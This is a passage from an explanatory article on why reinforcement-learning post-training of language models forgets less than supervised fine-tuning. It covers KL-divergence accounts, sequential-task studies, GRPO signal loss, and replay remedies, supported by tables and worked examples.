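$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{new task}}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_0(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|x)\right)\right]$$

The most thorough test used a small network that had learnt to recognise items of clothing and to tell odd digits from even ones. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for a picture of an even digit, so many different policies could score perfectly. When the network was trained further on digits alone, the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. Measures of how far the weights had moved explained between 34% and 58%. In the language models, the KL divergence explained 71%.

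The researchers then worked out which digit labels would keep the network closest to its original behaviour while still being correct. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The usual disadvantage of supervised fine-tuning therefore seems to come from the answers it trains on.

### Why learning from its own answers keeps a model close

Suppose a model answers a question wrongly half of the time and has two correct ways to answer it, with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1. If training keeps only the correct answers and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1, they become 0.8 and 0.2. If the model instead learns from a supervised dataset that always uses the rarer answer, they become 0 and 1. Both models are always right, but the KL divergence of the new policy from the old one is 0.69 with rescaling and 2.30 with the supervised dataset.

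Shenfeld and colleagues prove that an idealised form of policy-gradient learning ends at the perfect policy closest to the starting point. The proof needs assumptions that neural networks do not generally meet. In this example, ordinary gradient steps also push the probability of the more common answer above 0.8, because the model samples that answer more often.

An experiment on the chemistry questions supports the main idea. It compared two methods that trained on the model's own answers with two that used answers from outside. In each pair, one method learned from both mistakes and successes, and the other only from successes. The model forgot less with both methods that used its own answers, so learning from mistakes was not the reason. None of the reinforcement learning runs with the language model or the robot-control model included a KL penalty.

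*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) studies a toy model that mixes an old behaviour with a new one. Supervised training on new data alone drives the share of the old behaviour to zero, even though the model can represent both. The reinforcement learning version preserves the old behaviour, but its training target explicitly includes that behaviour, and ordinary rewards for a new task may not.

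### Five tasks in a row

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that earlier tests understated forgetting. Some used datasets released years before the model, so the model's original training may have included similar material. Luo and colleagues instead trained models that take both images and text on five recent tasks, in this order: medical questions, route finding, maths, visual puzzles and financial charts.

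The table gives accuracy in per cent for a model with four billion weights. GSPO is a variant of GRPO, the method described earlier that compares several answers to each problem. CPO is the researchers' own remedy.

| Method | All tasks, each just after its training | All tasks at the end | Route finding just after its training | Route finding at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.77 | 40.30 | 72.79 | 5.70 |
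| GRPO | 59.34 | 48.46 | 46.14 | 15.26 |
| GSPO | 70.07 | 55.93 | 85.85 | 43.20 |
| CPO | 69.73 | 67.32 | 83.64 | 73.71 |

Reinforcement learning clearly caused forgetting here, though less than supervised fine-tuning did. Both methods also weakened older abilities, lowering the model's average score on 11 outside benchmarks from 59.5 before the sequence to 50.9 with GSPO and 44.9 with supervised fine-tuning.

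Most of the difference from *RL's Razor* comes from the setting. Shenfeld and colleagues trained each model on one new task and tested abilities from its original training, whereas Luo and colleagues trained on five tasks and mainly tested skills the model had just learned. Both papers find that models forget less with reinforcement learning than with supervised fine-tuning. But the drop on the outside benchmarks contradicts any general claim that reinforcement learning leaves older abilities almost untouched.

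### Which KL divergence matters?

The two papers also disagree about the KL account. Luo and colleagues prove a limit on how much the average reward on an old task can change:

$$|\text{change in reward}| \le B\sqrt{\frac{H}{2}\,D_{\text{old}}}$$

B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum length of an answer in tokens (words or pieces of words), and D_old is the average KL divergence per token on questions from the old task. With rewards between 0 and 1 and answers of 500 tokens, a divergence of 0.0001 per token allows a loss of up to 16 percentage points. The divergence on questions from the new task does not limit the loss on the old task unless the two tasks are similar.

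This does not refute the correlation in *RL's Razor*, which compared many runs on the same new task. Luo and colleagues also describe *RL's Razor* as crediting the KL penalty in GRPO, although that paper's experiments with language and robot-control models left the penalty out. In Luo and colleagues' own test, the penalty raised GRPO's final average from 48.46% to 52.15% on the model with four billion weights but lowered it from 44.29% to 42.32% on one with two billion. Both models learnt the new tasks less well with the penalty.

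A large divergence does not always cause forgetting. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on science questions and found that reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's earlier abilities than supervised fine-tuning did, despite a larger KL divergence from the original model. Reinforcement learning also preserved about 68% of the attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) that the original model relied on for the task, compared with 52% for supervised fine-tuning. These results challenge *RL's Razor* only indirectly, because the researchers measured the divergence on old tasks and started reinforcement learning from the supervised model.

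### Protecting the weights that moved

CPO, short for Continual Policy Optimization, resembles elastic weight consolidation, which holds important weights in place. It judges importance by how far each weight moved during an earlier task, so it needs no old data and no extra gradients. After each task, the program finds the weights that moved most (the top 2.5% in each weight matrix, for the model in the table) and adds them to a protected set S. It then adds a penalty to the reinforcement learning loss:

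$$L = L_{\text{RL}} + \frac{\lambda}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\left|\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{previous}}\right|$$

The choice of weights and the form of the penalty both matter. Protecting the same number of random weights gave a final average of 56.15%, hardly better than GSPO alone. Squaring each movement in the penalty gave 57.36%, compared with 67.32% for CPO. Squaring penalizes small movements very little, and many of them can add up. CPO worked less well on the model with two billion weights, where route finding still ended at 23.71%, against 20.59% for GSPO.

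Other studies of training in sequence also have conflicting results. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports little forgetting in robot-control models, but only when learning from the model's own behaviour was combined with extensive earlier training and low-rank adaptation, which restricts fine-tuning to a small set of added weights. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) finds that training text models on chat and maths, one after the other, typically lowers performance on whichever came first.

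Conflicting rewards may explain some of these losses. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes a model trained by reinforcement learning on one domain after another, warns of forgetting when similar questions earn rewards for opposite behaviour, such as brief answers in one domain and detailed ones in another. Its successor, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), orders the training stages mainly to limit forgetting and uses distillation to recover scores that fell in earlier stages.

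### When a problem gives no training signal

Even on a fixed set of problems, the model's progress changes which ones it learns from. GRPO samples a group of answers to each problem and computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from that answer's reward. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. If six of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.75, so each correct answer has an advantage of 0.25 and each wrong one −0.75. Once all eight are correct, every advantage is 0 and the problem contributes nothing to the update. The same happens when all eight are wrong.

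For a problem that the model solves with probability p, the chance that a group of G answers contains both successes and failures is

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

If the model generates eight answers to a problem, the chance that they include both correct and incorrect ones is 99% for a problem it solves half the time and about 8% for one it solves 1% or 99% of the time. Training therefore concentrates on problems of medium difficulty, and this set changes as the model improves.

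Updates for those problems also affect the model's answers to the rest. In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, Nguyen and colleagues derive a version of the inner-product rule for language models, with an answer's advantage in place of the TD error. In their experiments, these side effects grew during training. Across pairs of checkpoints, larger drops in the probability of correct answers from these side effects went with larger losses in the model's ability to solve problems within 128 attempts.

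### Attained gain and unrecovered loss

Pass@1 is the average chance that a single answer is correct, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. For a problem with success rate m, pass@k is 1 − (1 − m)ᵏ. Suppose a model solves one problem 50% of the time and another 5% of the time, and after training the rates are 90% and 0%. Average pass@1 rises from 27.5% to 45%, but average pass@64 falls from 98% to 50% because the model no longer solves the second problem, which it used to solve occasionally.

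*Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, by Jingyan Shen, Stephanie Milani and colleagues, separates learning from forgetting one problem at a time. Attained gain is how far each problem's best success rate so far exceeds its starting rate, averaged over all problems. Unrecovered loss is how far the current rate has fallen below that best:

$$\text{attained gain} = \text{average of }(m_{\text{best}} - m_{\text{start}})$$

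$$\text{unrecovered loss} = \text{average of }(m_{\text{best}} - m_{\text{now}})$$

The change in average pass@1 equals the gain minus the loss. Three invented problems show how the average can rise while the model loses a skill:

| Problem | Start | Best | Now | Attained gain | Unrecovered loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 90% | 90% | 80 | 0 |
| B | 20% | 60% | 60% | 40 | 0 |
| C | 60% | 75% | 0% | 15 | 75 |
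| **Average** | **30%** | | **50%** | **45** | **25** |

The average success rate rose by 20 points, and a learning curve would show only that increase. Performance degradation, the earlier measure that compares the current average with the best average, could be zero here.

Chance can inflate both quantities. If a model's true success rate on a problem stays at 50% and the researchers sample 160 answers at each of 20 checkpoints, the best measured rate will be about 7 percentage points too high on average, which looks like forgetting. To correct for this, they pick the best checkpoint using half of the answers and calculate its success rate from the other half.

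### The same answers in two orders

Shen, Milani and colleagues tested whether the changing mix of data causes forgetting by reusing data from reinforcement learning in supervised training. They saved every answer with a positive advantage from GRPO runs on logic puzzles, maths and programming, which covered six combinations of task and model across three small models. Then they trained fresh copies of each model to reproduce these answers, one in the order GRPO had produced them and the other in shuffled order.

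The ordered copy had a higher attained gain in all six settings but also a greater unrecovered loss. Its final pass@1 was lower in four settings, and its pass@64 was lower in five. The contrast was largest for a Llama model on programming, where the ordered copy had an unrecovered loss of 12.4 points and a pass@1 of 53.2%, compared with 4.3 points and 57.0% for the shuffled copy. Both copies fitted the latest answers about equally well, but the ordered copy fitted older answers increasingly badly. On the Knights and Knaves logic puzzles, the ordered copy forgot more but finished with the higher pass@1, 51.0% against 47.9%.

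The two copies saw identical answers, so the order must have caused the difference. The researchers repeated the test with answers from groups that were entirely correct, which GRPO ignores, and the ordered copies still forgot more in every setting. This means the missing signal from mastered problems is not the only cause. The effect may differ in size in reinforcement learning, because the supervised copies trained with a learning rate at least ten times higher.

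### Replaying past successes

Replay can help during a real run, whereas shuffling would need answers the model has not yet generated. Shen, Milani and colleagues stored the model's correct answers and added a supervised term, with a weight of 0.1, to GRPO to raise the probability of these answers. Their method gives priority to problems with a low recent success rate. If the model last solved one problem in 2 of 16 attempts and another in 14 of 16, the first gets seven times the priority. A problem's priority drops to zero after each replay and recovers over one pass through the training set, so the method does not keep replaying the same few problems.

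Each pair below gives the result of standard GRPO, then the result with replay:

| Task and model | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@64 (%) | Pass@64 before training (%) | Unrecovered loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves, Qwen2.5-3B | 93.4, 96.6 | 98.0, 100.0 | 76.4 | 5.7, 2.4 |
| Cryptarithm, Qwen2.5-3B | 31.8, 58.6 | 31.8, 59.4 | 22.4 | 0.2, 1.7 |
| Maths, Qwen2.5-3B | 23.1, 25.5 | 54.0, 62.7 | 63.6 | 9.6, 3.4 |
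| Maths, Llama3.2-3B | 19.7, 19.9 | 42.7, 57.8 | 60.2 | 7.7, 1.7 |
| Maths, Qwen3-8B | 34.4, 41.3 | 68.8, 75.5 | 77.3 | 17.5, 4.5 |
| Programming, Qwen3-1.7B | 63.0, 65.2 | 70.3, 83.7 | 84.8 | 7.9, 4.1 |
| Programming, Qwen2.5-3B | 66.7, 67.0 | 80.0, 83.5 | 85.8 | 6.3, 3.2 |
| Programming, Llama3.2-3B | 60.5, 59.6 | 69.8, 77.9 | 80.8 | 9.1, 6.6 |

Forgetting can offset much of what a model gains from training. On maths, Qwen3-8B gained 28.2 points with standard training but lost 17.5 to forgetting, for a net improvement of 10.7. With replay, it gained only 22.1 points but lost 4.5, for a net improvement of 17.6.

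Replay lowered the attained gain in all six maths and programming settings. For Llama on programming, this outweighed the reduction in loss, so pass@1 ended slightly lower. Pass@64 stayed slightly below its value before training in all six settings, so replay prevented most but not all of the loss of rare solutions. Some of replay's benefit may come from extra practice, since each step trained the model on stored answers as well as the usual new ones.

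The table shows losses on test problems, which the models never practised. On maths, standard training also caused substantial losses on the training problems, which is stronger evidence of forgetting. On programming, the loss on training problems was small, so overfitting may explain part of the decline on test problems.

### How forgetting removes the training signal

Cryptarithm puzzles are additions in which letters stand for digits. Before training, the model solved them 0.4% of the time. With standard GRPO, it largely stopped improving within 150 steps, and the share of training puzzles with both right and wrong answers dropped quickly to zero. By then, pass@1 and pass@64 on the test puzzles were both 31.8%, so the model solved each puzzle either almost every time or never.

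A small loss of skill can produce this result. Suppose the success rate on a puzzle falls from 5% to 0.1%. With 16 answers per group, as in this experiment, the chance of at least one correct answer falls from 56% to 1.6%. The puzzle comes up about once every 173 steps, so the model would train for about 11,000 steps on average before its next success. A mastered puzzle recovers much more easily. If its success rate slips from 100% to 90%, the next group has an 81% chance of containing a mistake, which restores the training signal.

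The standard run had effectively converged, but the run with replay reached 58.6%. The stored answers can only come from puzzles the model has already solved, so the plateau was not simply the limit of what the model could discover.

Unrecovered loss is a poor measure of the problem here. When the success rate on that puzzle falls from 5% to 0.1%, the loss is only 4.9 points, but pass@64 drops from 96% to 6%. In Cryptarithm, the loss was smaller with standard training (0.2 points) than with replay (1.7 points) because the standard run had learnt less and so had less to lose.

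On maths, the plateau formed differently. The model still had problems to learn from and its attained gain kept rising, but new losses increasingly offset new gains. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in a model that reasons about images. That model's accuracy levelled off after about 100 steps, while the number of problems it had once solved but now got wrong kept rising.

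Qin and colleagues also rechecked problems that the model had answered correctly every time. In 269 of 1,275 checks, about 21%, it now gave some wrong answers. This could happen by chance without any forgetting, because a model with a steady 97% success rate makes at least one mistake in eight answers 22% of the time. The researchers also ran a more convincing, controlled comparison. Starting from the same checkpoint, they let the model practise mastered problems again either at once or after 5, 10, 20 or 40 steps, and longer delays left it further behind.

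The proposed remedy, ReMind, has the model answer mastered problems again instead of replaying its old answers. Every fifth step, these problems replace 10% of the batch, so the total number of answers generated doesn't increase. The average score across eight benchmarks rose from 60.25% with GRPO to 64.06% with ReMind.

### KL penalties and larger models

A KL penalty towards the original model protects what that model could already do, but does nothing specific to protect skills gained during training. Shen, Milani and colleagues tested two penalty strengths. On maths, both reduced learning and still left a greater unrecovered loss than replay did. On programming, where the original model could already solve most problems within 64 attempts, the stronger penalty preserved that ability but sharply limited new gains.

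Replay also allowed higher learning rates. On maths, standard GRPO collapsed at learning rates of 3 × 10⁻⁶ and 6 × 10⁻⁶, and the KL penalty did not reliably prevent this, but training with replay stayed stable.

They also tried comparing each answer with the average of the last 64 or 128 rewards for the same problem. A group of entirely wrong answers then still gives a training signal if the model has solved the problem before. On programming, this improved pass@1, but the model forgot more than it did with replay, because this method discourages the current mistakes without showing the model its old solution.

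The models in these experiments had at most eight billion weights because longer runs with larger models exceeded the researchers' computing budget. The researchers expect the problem to remain in larger models, whose training data would still depend on their own answers, but think greater capacity could reduce interference and make the forgetting less severe.
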